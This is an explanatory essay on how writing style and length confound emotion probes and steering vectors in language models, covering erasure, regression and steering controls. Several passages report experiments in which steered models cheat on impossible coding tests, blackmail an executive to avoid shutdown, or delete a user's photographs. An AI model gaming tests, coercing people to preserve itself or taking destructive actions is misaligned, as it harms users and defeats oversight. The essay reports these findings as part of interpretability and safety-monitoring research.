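The main objection to matching style is that it can remove some of the emotion, because people express fear and anger partly through exclamation marks and short clauses. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) describes a 2018 study in which Symeonidis and colleagues treated such punctuation as a sign of emotion. Before deleting punctuation, they replaced repeated marks with tags such as "multiQuestionMark" to keep the information.

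Length can also be part of how a text expresses an emotion. In one of Anthropic's "desperate" stories, a rejected soccer player writes her coach a 1,200-word email with bullet points, and a short email would seem less desperate. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Gemini models, found that longer replies tended to get higher sycophancy scores, with a rank correlation of 0.178 across 1,200 replies, reaching 0.548 within one category.

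The judges may have favored long replies, or the long replies may have contained more flattery because praise adds length. In the category about validating a user's ego, the correlation was −0.163, because the most sycophantic replies were short and effusive. A general bias toward length therefore can't explain all the results, but the audit couldn't separate the two explanations further.

A drop in performance after matching is therefore ambiguous. Suppose a fear probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on natural texts and 0.80 on texts rewritten in one register. The probe may have relied on a confound, or the rewriting may have removed real expressions of fear. How to interpret the drop depends on the target state.

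If the probe is meant to measure an emotion concept in use, it should work in any style, so 0.80 is the more relevant figure. The rewritten texts must still describe frightening situations, or the probe has nothing to detect.

Scoring identical words in different contexts avoids this problem. In two versions of an Anthropic prompt, a user says that things in their marriage have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words. In the late layers, the "happy" scores still differed on the shared description. The style of that description can't explain the difference because the wording is identical, although attention may simply carry "good" or "hard" forward.

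If the target is an emotion expressed in text, punctuation and rhythm are part of what the probe should measure. "Get out!!!" expresses more anger than "Please leave", so removing the exclamation marks before building the probe would be a mistake. A more useful control is to include texts that express other emotions with exclamation marks, since "We won!!!" shouldn't get a high score for anger.

Human ratings can help decide the unclear cases. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), participants used a scale from 0 to 7 to rate the intensity of the emotions they perceived in each text. Researchers could collect the same ratings for calm stories in clipped and flowing prose. If readers perceive more anger in the clipped versions, a probe for expressed anger should score those versions higher. If readers perceive no difference but the probe still scores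 the clipped versions higher, style is a confound.

Some emotions may be expressed mostly through writing style. In Hollowell's study, the vector for "playful", one of the emotions with a distinctive register, separated playful stories from natural text by 3.86 standard deviations. The vectors for "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt" each separated their own stories by less than 1.2. Rewriting a playful story in formal prose might remove its playfulness, while bad news can remain upsetting in almost any style.

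To test a probe for a lasting emotional state, researchers need to vary a character's feeling and way of talking independently. Giving the same lines to characters with different feelings would rule out the wording of those lines as an explanation for the probe's results. Anthropic's neutral-topic transcripts came closest to this. A stricter version would pair every dialogue with every emotion and include characters whose feelings are clear only from earlier events, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting an earlier description of the feeling.

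## Can style be removed from the activations or the scores?

Matching texts for length and style isn't always practical. Researchers can instead subtract style afterward, from the emotion vector, the activations or the scores. This requires estimating how style affects them, and a poor estimate can remove the emotion or leave the style in place.

### Projecting out the main directions of neutral text

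Texts without emotion still differ in wording, length and subject, so their activations show some of the variation that has nothing to do with emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, kept enough of the main directions to explain 50% of the variance, and removed the emotion vectors' components along them. If $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are these directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, the cleaned vector is

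$$v' = v - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (v \cdot u_j)\,u_j.$$

A text's score then no longer depends on how far its activation extends along any of the removed directions.

Whether this removes style depends on what the directions represent. Suppose an emotion vector is $(1, 0.8)$, with desperation on the first axis and clipped prose on the second. If neutral texts vary mainly in how clipped they are, the main direction is $(0, 1)$, and projecting it out leaves $(1, 0)$, which removes the style component and keeps all of the desperation.

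Now suppose that the more clipped neutral texts are also slightly more urgent, so that the main direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The emotion vector's component along it is $0.6 + 0.64 = 1.24$, and the projection gives

$$(1, 0.8) - 1.24\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.256, -0.192).$$

The vector has lost three quarters of its length, falling from 1.28 to 0.32, but its cosine with the desperation axis has risen only from 0.78 to 0.80. Clipped prose used to raise the score and now lowers it. An average desperate story scores 0.32, while a calm story in flowing prose, at $(0, -1)$, scores 0.60. Removing a large part of a vector therefore doesn't show that the rest is a cleaner measure of desperation.

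The analysis can find only the style variation that the neutral texts contain. If those texts are all equally plain, it finds no direction for clipped prose and leaves that part of the vector untouched. Anthropic's neutral transcripts are dialogues between a person and an AI, which probably contain few breathless fragments or mentions of sweaty palms, so the projection may do little about such habits. Using neutral texts from several writers, with both blunt instructions and flowing descriptions, would let the analysis find more of the variation.

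The published studies all use the 50% rule, but it can remove very different things because their neutral texts differ. Anthropic didn't release its transcripts, so Hollowell generated 500 dialogues with the same prompt. *Reading Between The Lines* used 250 neutral stories, and van der Ben and colleagues used 40. With one average activation per story, 40 stories can vary along at most 39 directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

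### Does the projection help?

Sofroniew and colleagues report that the projection smoothed some of the token-to-token fluctuations in score, but that their qualitative findings still hold with the raw vectors. The findings therefore don't depend on a somewhat arbitrary cleaning step. However, this isn't evidence that the vectors are free of style, because raw and cleaned vectors would give similar results either if there was little style to remove or if the projection failed to remove it.

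In Gemma, the projection removed 18% of the squared length of Hollowell's vectors. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.681 to 0.720 for pleasantness and from 0.619 to 0.668 for arousal. These gains are small for a comparison based on 45 emotion words. At the embedding layer, the same procedure raised the correlation for pleasantness from 0.378 to 0.479 but lowered it for arousal from 0.282 to 0.179. The empty peaks on digits and punctuation described earlier also came from cleaned vectors.

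*Reading Between The Lines* reports that, after the projection, the correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9 out of 23 on held-out stories, compared with 12 by chance. The cleaned vectors therefore distinguish the emotions in such stories, but showing that cleaning helped would require a comparison with the raw vectors.

### Khan and colleagues' comparison of raw and denoised vectors

Khan and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in November 2026, using Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Their data came from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labeled by emotion. From 7,417 comments with a single label, they built vectors for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. Each vector is the average activation for one emotion minus the average for the other seven. They then made a second, "denoised" set of vectors by applying the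 50% rule to 12,810 neutral comments from the same collection.

Each vector was tested on how well its score alone separated comments with its emotion from the rest, using 879 held-out comments. Denoising raised the AUROC, averaged over emotions and layers, from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one. The raw vectors were only a little better than chance, and the denoised ones were quite good.

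At the layers the researchers chose for later experiments, a single direction explained more than 99% of the variance in the neutral activations. The 50% rule removed only that direction, as would any threshold from 30% to 70%. The improvement at those layers came from removing one dominant source of variation, so it is weak evidence of how well the rule removes the many subtler features that make up a writing style.

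The researchers don't identify the direction, but it may reflect length. In many language models, the first token of a text has a far larger activation than the others. Khan and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in each comment, so a large first activation would affect the average much more in a short comment. If the first token has a value of 3,000 along some direction and the others have 0, the average is 300 for a comment of 10 tokens and 100 for one of 30. The averages would then vary mostly with length. Anthropic's method avoids this by starting at the 50th token. Anyone with the activations could test this by correlating each comment's value along the direction with its token count.

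Khan and colleagues also tested whether the vectors contain information about sentiment. They trained a logistic-regression classifier to predict whether a text is positive or negative from its scores on all eight vectors. The texts were sentences from movie reviews (SST-2) and tweets (TweetEval). The table compares the accuracy of this classifier with that of two others, one that uses scores on random directions and one that uses the full activation.

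| Model | Texts | Raw vectors | Denoised vectors | Random directions | Full activation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5B | Movie reviews | 81.9% | 81.8% | 63.1% | 89.1% |
| 0.5B | Tweets | 88.7% | 88.0% | 53.1% | 91.7% |
| 3B | Movie reviews | 79.1% | 78.2% | 62.0% | 91.3% |
| 3B | Tweets | 90.7% | 90.1% | 54.2% | 93.5% |

The researchers conclude that denoising did not consistently improve sentiment probing. Accuracy fell slightly in all four cases, while AUROC barely changed. They also gave classifiers the model's own sentiment judgment together with the emotion scores, and tested them on similar texts and on 20,000 Amazon reviews. Classifiers using the raw vectors were more accurate than those using the denoised vectors in seven of the eight comparisons, but no difference exceeded 0.3 percentage points.

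Denoising helped a lot in the emotion validation but not at all in the classifier test, probably because a trained classifier can learn to cancel the effects of style itself. Suppose a text's length adds 5 to both its joy and sadness scores. Each score alone is then misleading, but their difference is unaffected, so training can find weights that cancel the effect of length. The emotion validation used each score by itself, so this effect could not cancel. If this explanation is right, denoising matters most for a monitor that uses a single emotion vector.

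Denoising also brought the emotion vectors closer to a sentiment direction that the researchers built separately from labeled texts. To measure this, they subtracted the average of the four negative emotion vectors from the average of the four positive ones. For tweets, the cosine similarity between this difference and the sentiment direction rose from 0.076 to 0.717 in the smaller model and from 0.166 to 0.664 in the larger one, probably because the removed direction had dominated the raw vectors.

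None of these tests holds style constant while emotion varies. If angry comments tend to be terse and neutral comments vary little in terseness, the denoised anger vector could still respond to terse prose and score well on held-out comments. (The researchers also ablated both sets of vectors, but that tests their effect on the model's output.)

### Erasing a labeled feature

Researchers who know which model wrote each text, or whether each text is long or short, can use those labels to remove the feature directly. This is known as concept erasure. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection. To remove the writer, for example, researchers train a linear classifier to predict the writer from the activations. If its weights are $w$, they replace each activation with

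$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w,$$

which makes that classifier useless. They then train a new classifier on the changed activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear classifier can predict the writer better than by guessing the most common one.

The repetition is necessary because many directions may carry some information about the writer, but each round also removes more of the other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) used a single projection to remove gender from word embeddings, projecting out the difference between the two groups' average embeddings. This hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and disturbed the remaining structure less.

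*LEACE* (2023) explains why averages matter so much. It proves that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, by any of a broad class of error measures, exactly when every group has the same average activation. The method that gives the paper its name, least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Its formula is

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu).$$

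Here $\mu$ is the overall average. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ projects onto the part correlated with the label, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling.

With two writers, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that has an inverse, the formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta,$$

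where $\delta$ is the difference between the writers' average activations. The fraction estimates how strongly an activation resembles one writer rather than the other, using the same direction as the Fisher discriminant. The formula then subtracts that share of $\delta$. It needs writer labels to estimate $\delta$ and $\Sigma$, but not to clean a new text.

### When style and emotion vary together

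Erasure is least reliable when style and emotion are strongly correlated, which is also when it is most needed. Suppose that half of the stories are desperate and half are calm, and that 90% of the desperate stories and 10% of the calm ones are in clipped prose. Each story has a value of 1 or 0 on a desperation axis and on a clipped-prose axis, in that order. The clipped stories average $(0.9, 1)$ and the others $(0.1, 0)$, so the apparent direction for clipped prose is $(0.8, 1)$, with a desperation component almost as large as its style component. Projecting this direction out of the emotion vector, $(1, 0.8)$, leaves about $(0.22, -0.18)$. The result has lost more than three quarters of its length, and its cosine with the desperation axis is 0.78, the same as before.

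In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a classifier for an unwanted feature can use the main task's features even when the unwanted feature's own signal would be enough for perfect accuracy. In their experiments, iterative nullspace projection removed more of the main task's information as the correlation between the two labels rose. Eventually the main classifier was guessing at random. The method could also damage a main classifier that hadn't used the unwanted feature.

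One solution is to estimate the style direction from texts with the same emotion. Among the desperate stories, the clipped ones are at $(1, 1)$ and the flowing ones at $(1, 0)$. The difference is $(0, 1)$, and projecting it out of the emotion vector leaves $(1, 0)$. This method requires enough stories in the rarer combinations, such as desperate stories in flowing prose. A crossed design provides them, but if researchers also build the emotion vector from those stories, they have much less need for erasure.

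*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) offers an alternative, SPLICE, which removes linear information about one label while preserving the covariance between the activations and a second label, here emotion. In tests on job biographies and toxic text, SPLICE tended to preserve accuracy better than other methods when the two labels were strongly correlated. But it would also preserve any unlabeled style features that vary with the emotion label.

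### What linear erasure leaves behind

Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection to word embeddings, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network trained on the projected embeddings still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy, so the embeddings retained nonlinear information about gender.

An ordinary linear probe can't draw a curved boundary, so such traces matter less to it than to a neural network. But they can still affect a text's overall score, depending on how researchers combine the token scores. Suppose every token by one writer scores 0, while another writer's tokens alternate between −1 and 1. Both averages are 0, but the maximum is 0 for the first writer and 1 for the second. A monitor that uses the highest token score would flag the second writer's texts more often.

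AUROC can also reveal a feature after linear erasure, which guarantees only that the groups have equal average scores. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative when these averages are equal if the measure depends on ranking. For example, suppose that three of every four long texts score 1 and the fourth scores −3, while every short text scores 0. Both groups average 0, but a random long text outranks a random short one 75% of the time.

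Two writers can also have the same average style over a whole dataset but differ within each emotion. Suppose that one writer uses clipped prose for fear and flowing prose for calm, and the other does the reverse. If each wrote the same number of stories for each emotion, their overall averages for clipped prose are equal, so erasing the writer changes nothing on that axis. Yet the writers' styles still differ within the fear stories, and a fear probe that responds to clipped prose would work for only one of them. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this problem when removing gender information, which could be hidden in a dataset as a whole but recoverable among nurses. To address it, they trained each round's classifier on examples from one randomly chosen class, such as a single profession. For an emotion probe, the class would be an emotion.

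Nonlinear erasure can remove more. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a feature became steadily harder to recover as its method kept fewer dimensions of the data. For an emotion probe, this risks removing the emotion as well. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes the usual choice as between linear methods, which have proofs but are incomplete, and nonlinear methods, which work better in tests but offer few guarantees. After nonlinear erasure, it can be unclear whether a feature is gone or just harder to find. The paper proposes a nonlinear method with guarantees, but they hold only under certain conditions on the whole population of texts.

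For an emotion probe, a crossed design is a more relevant test than trying to recover style from the activations, because it shows directly whether style still affects the emotion score.

### Adjusting the scores by regression

Regression adjustment leaves the vector and activations unchanged and corrects the scores instead. Let $s_i$ be the score of text $i$, $L_i$ its length and $X_i$ its number of exclamation marks per sentence. Researchers fit

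$$s_i = a + b\,L_i + c\,X_i + e_i$$

and keep the remainder $e_i$, the part of the score that length and exclamation marks don't predict. They can add other measures, such as average sentence length or the number of headings.

Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by which of two answers people prefer, uses a similar adjustment. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that controlling for length and formatting changed the ranking. Arena later also controlled for emojis and emotional tone, with a language model rating tone on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for a lively style, fell in the adjusted ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. In this adjustment, emotional tone is the confound and answer quality is the target.

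Arena's regression estimates the chatbots' strengths and the effects of style together. The equivalent for a probe is to include the emotion label in the regression. Leaving it out can remove much of the difference between emotions along with the effect of length. Suppose that half of the stories are about fear and half are calm. The fear stories average 200 tokens and the calm ones 100, with a standard deviation of 50 within each group. The probe scores every fear story 1 and every calm story 0, regardless of length. A regression on length alone has a slope of 0.005 per token, which amounts to 0.5 over the 100-token difference, so correcting for length shrinks the gap between the groups from 1 to 0.5. A regression that also includes the emotion label correctly gives length a slope of 0 and leaves the gap at 1.

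Researchers can estimate $b$ and $c$ from labeled texts and subtract those effects from a monitor's scores on new, unlabeled texts, as long as length and punctuation affect both sets of scores in the same way. Like partial correlation, this adjustment can also remove some of the real emotion signal if longer texts express more emotion.

Subtraction also can't undo the dilution from averaging over tokens. In the earlier example, the same emotional passage scored 1.2 in a short text and 0.24 in a long one, while neutral text scored 0. A length adjustment shifts emotional and neutral scores equally at each length, so the gap between them is still 1.2 for the short text and 0.24 for the long one. Changing how the token scores are combined would work better.

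Regression can adjust only for measured features. Arena acknowledges that its analysis is observational and may miss other confounds, such as more positive answers also tending to be better. A probe that responds to mentions of sweaty palms would still do so after adjustment for length, punctuation and headings, unless the researchers had also measured those mentions and adjusted for them.

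## Do steering and ablation rule out a style explanation?

Adjusting a probe's vector or scores removes only the style features that researchers have identified. Intervening on the model seems to avoid this limitation. In steering, researchers add a vector to the activations while the model runs and observe how its output changes. In ablation, they remove one or more directions and observe what the model loses.

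The argument for interventions is that a vector for surface style should change how a model writes but not its decisions. If adding a "desperate" vector makes a model cheat on a task, or adding a "blissful" vector changes which activity it prefers, the vector seems to represent more than short sentences or exclamation marks. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require listing possible confounds.

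### Anthropic's preference experiment

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between the two activities, labeled A and B, in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They recorded which letter had the higher probability of being the model's answer, then converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

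The researchers also measured how strongly each emotion probe responded to each activity. Scores on the "blissful" probe correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and scores on the "hostile" probe at −0.74. By themselves, these correlations could come from wording, since pleasant and unpleasant activities are described in different words.

For the steering test, the researchers split the activities into two groups of 32 and left one group unchanged. To the tokens describing the other group's activities, they added an emotion vector at a strength of 0.5, or half the average length of an activation. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with a rival would then win about 77% of their comparisons with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile"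 added.

Across the 35 vectors tested, the effect of steering on preference correlated at 0.85 with the probe's original correlation with preference. Vectors of equal strength moved preferences in opposite directions, so general disruption of the model can't explain the results. The model also wrote no text before choosing, so a change in writing style can't have influenced its choice.

However, the vector could have changed how the model processed the tone of the descriptions. If the "blissful" vector partly represents warm, polite prose, adding it might have the same effect as describing the activity more warmly. The 0.85 correlation doesn't exclude this, and a single axis from unpleasant to pleasant could produce much of that correlation.

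The same researchers also tested longer tasks. In seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector at a strength of −0.1 and about 70% of the time at +0.1. In another test, where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it did so in 72% of trials with "desperate" at +0.05 and in none at −0.05. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so pleasantness alone doesn't explain this behavior.

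In one published transcript, the model cheated under "desperate" steering without any visible sign of emotion, which counts against frantic wording as the explanation. Subtracting the "calm" vector also increased cheating, but there the model wrote in capitals and interrupted itself. In both cases the model reasoned in text before acting, so a change in style could have affected the decision. For example, if a vector shortened the reasoning, the model might write out fewer honest alternatives.

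### A mixed vector can act through either part

The invented emotion vector from earlier, $v = (1, 0.8)$, mixes desperation with clipped prose. Suppose that some behavior changes by $g_d$ for each unit of desperation added to the activations and by $g_c$ for each unit of clipped prose. Steering with strength $\alpha$ then changes the behavior by about

$$\Delta y = \alpha\,\frac{g_d + 0.8\,g_c}{1.28}.$$

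Steering at strength 1 changes the behavior by 0.78 if the behavior depends only on desperation, with $g_d = 1$, and by the same amount if it depends only on clipped prose, with $g_c = 1.25$. We therefore can't tell from this result which part of the vector was responsible.

Even a steering effect that comes entirely from desperation wouldn't validate the probe's score. The probe would still rank the blunt assembly instructions above the desperate letter, because clipped prose raises the score whether or not it affects the behavior. Steering tests what happens when researchers add the vector, but it doesn't test what raises the score in ordinary text, which is what a monitor depends on.

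Vectors for style also change a model's output. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B-IT with a vector for using analogies, a feature of how a text explains something. At strength 1.0, the output's rating for analogies rose from 2.74 to 3.53. On creative-writing prompts, the average response also grew from 49 to 57 tokens. Subtracting the vector on prompts that naturally invite analogies lowered the rating from 3.22 to 2.41. We would therefore expect a reliable effect in both directions from a style vector as well as from an emotion vector.

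*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* treats emotion as a kind of style, meaning how something is said rather than what is said. The researchers built a vector for each emotion from labeled Reddit comments, in nearly the same way as the emotion vectors described earlier were built. They added each vector at every layer of a Llama 3 model, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35, and 190 people rated the generated texts.

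On a scale from 0 to 7, perceived disgust rose from 0.75 without steering to 4.86 at the highest strength, and fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80. Anger, sadness and joy rose less, and surprise didn't rise. The effect sizes in the abstract, 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, are for differences between target emotions, while those for steering strength are 0.291 and 0.113. Stronger steering also made the texts harder to understand, and the researchers excluded strengths above 0.35 because the output often became incoherent.

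These ratings are good evidence that steering changes the emotion readers perceive. But readers perceive emotion through the wording, so a vector that changed only the wording could produce the same ratings. The ratings may be enough to validate a probe of expressed emotion, but they don't rule out the style explanation for a probe meant to detect an emotion concept the model is using.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to separate anger from joy, then used its direction to steer LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The only prompt was "Write one sentence." Three people rated 80 sentences from 1 to 10 for positivity and coherence. Sentences steered toward joy averaged 7.29 for positivity, and those steered toward anger averaged 1.08. All three raters agreed on which sentences were positive and which were negative.

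The anger sentences averaged 2.43 for coherence and the joy sentences 8.45. About 40% of the recognizable words in the anger sentences were expletives, while the joy sentences contained none. Choi and Weber conclude that the directions take part in the model's generation of emotion. But a direction that represented only swearing would also lead to very negative ratings, so the ratings don't show whether the direction represents anger or profanity. The same concern applies to the Anthropic "angry" vector, since an expletive is among the five tokens it raises most.

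### Producing the words and reporting the state

A steering vector can push emotion words into any answer, so asking the steered model what it is experiencing may not rule out a style explanation. Ferrara (2026) tested this in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, using a pain direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had identified in open models. Pain isn't one of the emotions in the Anthropic study, but the problem is the same.

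Ferrara first steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten neutral prompts ending in "I feel:". At the three doses he tested, words such as "guilty", "ashamed" and "worthless" appeared in 3, 9 and 10 of the ten completions, and they appeared in none without steering. The direction strongly affected vocabulary, but it produced self-critical words and never words for physical pain.

He then added the direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer, and asked in a new turn whether anything had changed. The model could choose pain, sadness, fear, a change without emotion, or nothing. Because a model could infer that something was wrong from its own gloomy words, he also ran a text-only control in which the model saw its altered answer but received no steering.

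In 35 of 36 combinations of model, question wording and dose, the 7B and 8B models never named pain. In the remaining combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials with steering and in 3 of the same 120 when given only the text, so steering added almost nothing beyond the effect of the text.

Keeping the direction active during the question seemed to change this. At the highest steering dose, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgments of a neutral passage presented as someone else's writing. The direction was affecting any answer about emotion, and without the neutral passage, the 37.8% could easily be mistaken for self-report.

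Ferrara also steered with directions for joy, anger, calm, the ocean, bread and music. At a middle dose, each direction's own vocabulary appeared in 90–100% of Llama's completions. The bread direction made the model write about bread much as the joy direction made it write about joy, so producing the expected words is weak evidence that a vector represents an emotional state.

A direction can also upweight words for an emotion while making the text deny that emotion. The "emotion deflection" vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues found for negative emotions upweight tokens related to the hidden emotion. But when they steered with the fear deflection vector, a character whose life was threatened over a $30,000 debt said that he wasn't afraid of anything. A count of fear words would not distinguish denying fear from expressing it.

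### Random directions and matching by size

Any large enough change to the activations can affect a model's output. The standard control repeats the intervention with random vectors of the same length. If the emotion vector has a much larger effect, the size of the change can't explain the difference.

One random direction isn't a sufficient control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the rate of the measured behavior by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The direction under study had much larger effects, but the paper describes the single random direction as a limited control.

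Khan and colleagues steered two Qwen models with the difference between the averages of their positive and negative emotion vectors, and compared its effect with those of 50 random directions. They measured the effect as the change in how strongly each model favored the label "positive" over "negative". After they removed the main direction of neutral text, the difference had a larger effect than any of the random directions on both tweets and film reviews. Before this removal, it didn't exceed the largest random effect in any of the tests.

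But random directions are a poor control for style. In a space with 896 dimensions, as in the smaller Qwen model, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any other direction, so it has almost no overlap with a direction for desperation or one for clipped prose. An emotion vector and a style vector can both outperform it because each points along something the model uses. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, for instance, random vectors of equal length left the main score unchanged at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94.

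Matching the size of an ablation is harder, because activations extend further along some directions than others. Khan and colleagues removed the seven-dimensional space containing their raw emotion vectors. This lowered accuracy at identifying the sentiment of 600 tweets by 9.33 points in the 0.5B model and 9.67 in the 3B model, while removing a random seven-dimensional space lowered it by only 0.78 and 0.46 points. However, removing the emotion space also changed the activations much more. In the 0.5B model, the change was 4.66% of their squared length, compared with 0.77% for the random space. In the 3B model, it was 8.10% compared with 0.35%.

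To make the changes equal, the researchers removed only a fraction $\beta$ of the emotion component:

$$h' = h - \beta\,QQ^\top h.$$

Here the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the emotion space. The squared size of the change is proportional to $\beta^2$, so matching the size of a random removal requires a $\beta$ of roughly 0.41 in the smaller model and 0.21 in the larger one. The researchers chose $\beta$ separately for each text. The table gives the excess loss, which is how many more points of accuracy the model lost than it did with a random removal of the same size. The p-values are Holm-corrected for the greater chance of a false positive when running eight tests.

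| Texts | Model | Raw vectors: excess loss | Corrected p | Denoised vectors: excess loss | Corrected p |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tweets | 0.5B | 2.39 | 0.002 | 2.23 | 0.001 |
| Tweets | 3B | 1.10 | 0.042 | 1.19 | 0.048 |
| Film reviews | 0.5B | 0.66 | 0.298 | 0.15 | 0.566 |
| Film reviews | 3B | 0.57 | 0.110 | 0.40 | 0.566 |

On tweets, matching reduced the gap between emotion and random removal from 8.55 to 2.39 points in the smaller model and from 9.21 to 1.10 in the larger one. The remaining 2.39 points are about 14 of the 600 tweets. The evidence for the larger model is borderline, since stricter confidence intervals excluded zero only for the smaller one. None of the film-review results remained significant after correction. The researchers had also inspected the tweet sample earlier, so they call both analyses exploratory.

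The matched results show that much of the original gap came from the size of the change. They don't measure the emotion space's full contribution, because most of the emotion component remains when $\beta$ is 0.21.

The remaining loss on tweets isn't specific to emotion either. The emotion spaces contained 41–67% of the squared length of a separately built sentiment direction, while random spaces contained about 1% or less. If the models use exclamation marks to judge the sentiment of tweets, and the emotion space also encodes exclamation marks, removing that space would reduce accuracy too. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend building controls from data instead of using random directions.

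### A style vector as the control

A more informative control would be a style or length vector of the same size, tested on an outcome that doesn't depend on the output's wording. Researchers could build the style vector from a crossed set of stories, as the average activation for clipped calm stories minus the average for flowing calm ones. The length vector could be the average activation for long versions of stories minus the average for short versions of the same events.

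They would then repeat the preference experiment with these vectors. The simplest way to match the vectors is to make them equal in length, but vectors of equal length can disrupt the model by different amounts. Ferrara rescaled his random directions until they changed the model's next-token probabilities as much as the pain direction did, to within 3%. The same adjustment would work for a style vector.

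The result would give a rough estimate of how much style contributes. Suppose the "hostile" vector had the same mixture as the invented one, with clipped prose making up 0.62 of it after scaling to length 1. The clipped-prose part would account for about 31 of the 303 points if a pure clipped-prose vector of equal size lowered the Elo scores by 50 points, and about 250 if it lowered them by 400. This assumes that the effects add up and that the style vector doesn't itself contain hostility.

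As a simpler check that doesn't require steering, researchers could describe the same 64 activities in warm, plain and curt language and measure how much the Elo scores change. If rewording barely changes the model's choices, the tone of the descriptions probably doesn't explain shifts of 200 or 300 points.

Tests that compare an emotion direction with a style vector seem to be rare. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Choi and Weber ran one. In the nearest example, Ferrara had models choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80% of trials when steered with the pain direction and in 29% when steered with a sadness direction of equal norm. For the 7B version, the rates were 44% and 20%.

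Any style that the pain and sadness directions share equally can't explain the gap, and the comparison also makes a general push toward negative emotion unlikely as an explanation. But the two directions may differ in style. The pain direction made Llama's writing self-critical at lower doses than the sadness direction did. Steering with a vector for self-critical prose, matched in size, would show whether a self-critical style alone makes a model more likely to delete the photographs.

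## How far do the controls hold on a model's own conversations?

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually knew which emotion a text or situation was meant to convey. But a probe used as a monitor scores conversations that nobody has labeled. Researchers can compare its scores with the tone of the model's replies or with the model's reports about itself, but the model wrote both the replies and the reports. The model's wording habits could therefore affect the probe and the comparison in the same way.

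Style and length are also harder to control when a model processes its own conversations. The model wrote part of the text it is probed on, so a comparison of two models is also a comparison of text by two different writers. Models differ in verbosity. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5's replies in multi-turn safety tests tend to be longer and more detailed than is desirable.

The main published case is Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 7, 2026). A system card is a report on a model's tests that the developer publishes with the model. This one also assesses model welfare, which concerns whether the model has experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic used emotion probes as part of the evidence, but did not treat their scores as evidence for or against subjective experience.

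### The readings on Claude Mythos Preview

The researchers generated 450 questions about the model's circumstances, such as shutdown, memory and its lack of legal rights. One question was how the model feels about the conversation ending. For each question, they scored the last token before the model's response, then averaged the scores of related emotions into six clusters: sadness, tranquility, urgency, joy, anger and fear.

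They also subtracted the average scores on a set of simple factual questions. If $s_k(x)$ is the score of emotion probe $k$ on prompt $x$, $F$ is the set of factual questions and $C$ is a cluster of emotions, the adjusted score is

$$S_C(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{k \in C}\left(s_k(x) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}s_k(f)\right).$$

The subtraction removes any constant offset in a probe's scores, which was probably the problem with the averages in *Gemotions*. It also removes whatever the chat format adds equally to every prompt. But a factual question usually calls for a short, direct answer, while a question about shutdown invites a longer, heavily qualified answer in the first person. If the sadness vectors partly represent that kind of prose, the adjusted score still includes the effect of this difference in style.

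A closer baseline would use questions that invite equally hesitant introspection about something unemotional, such as how the model chooses between two synonyms.

The researchers then compared the questions about the model's own circumstances with prompts in which a user expresses mild distress. In most of the models, the two sets gave similar results, with more sadness and less joy than the factual questions. But Mythos Preview had clearly higher sadness scores for user distress than for its own circumstances. This could mean that it represents its circumstances less negatively than the other models do, or user distress more negatively.

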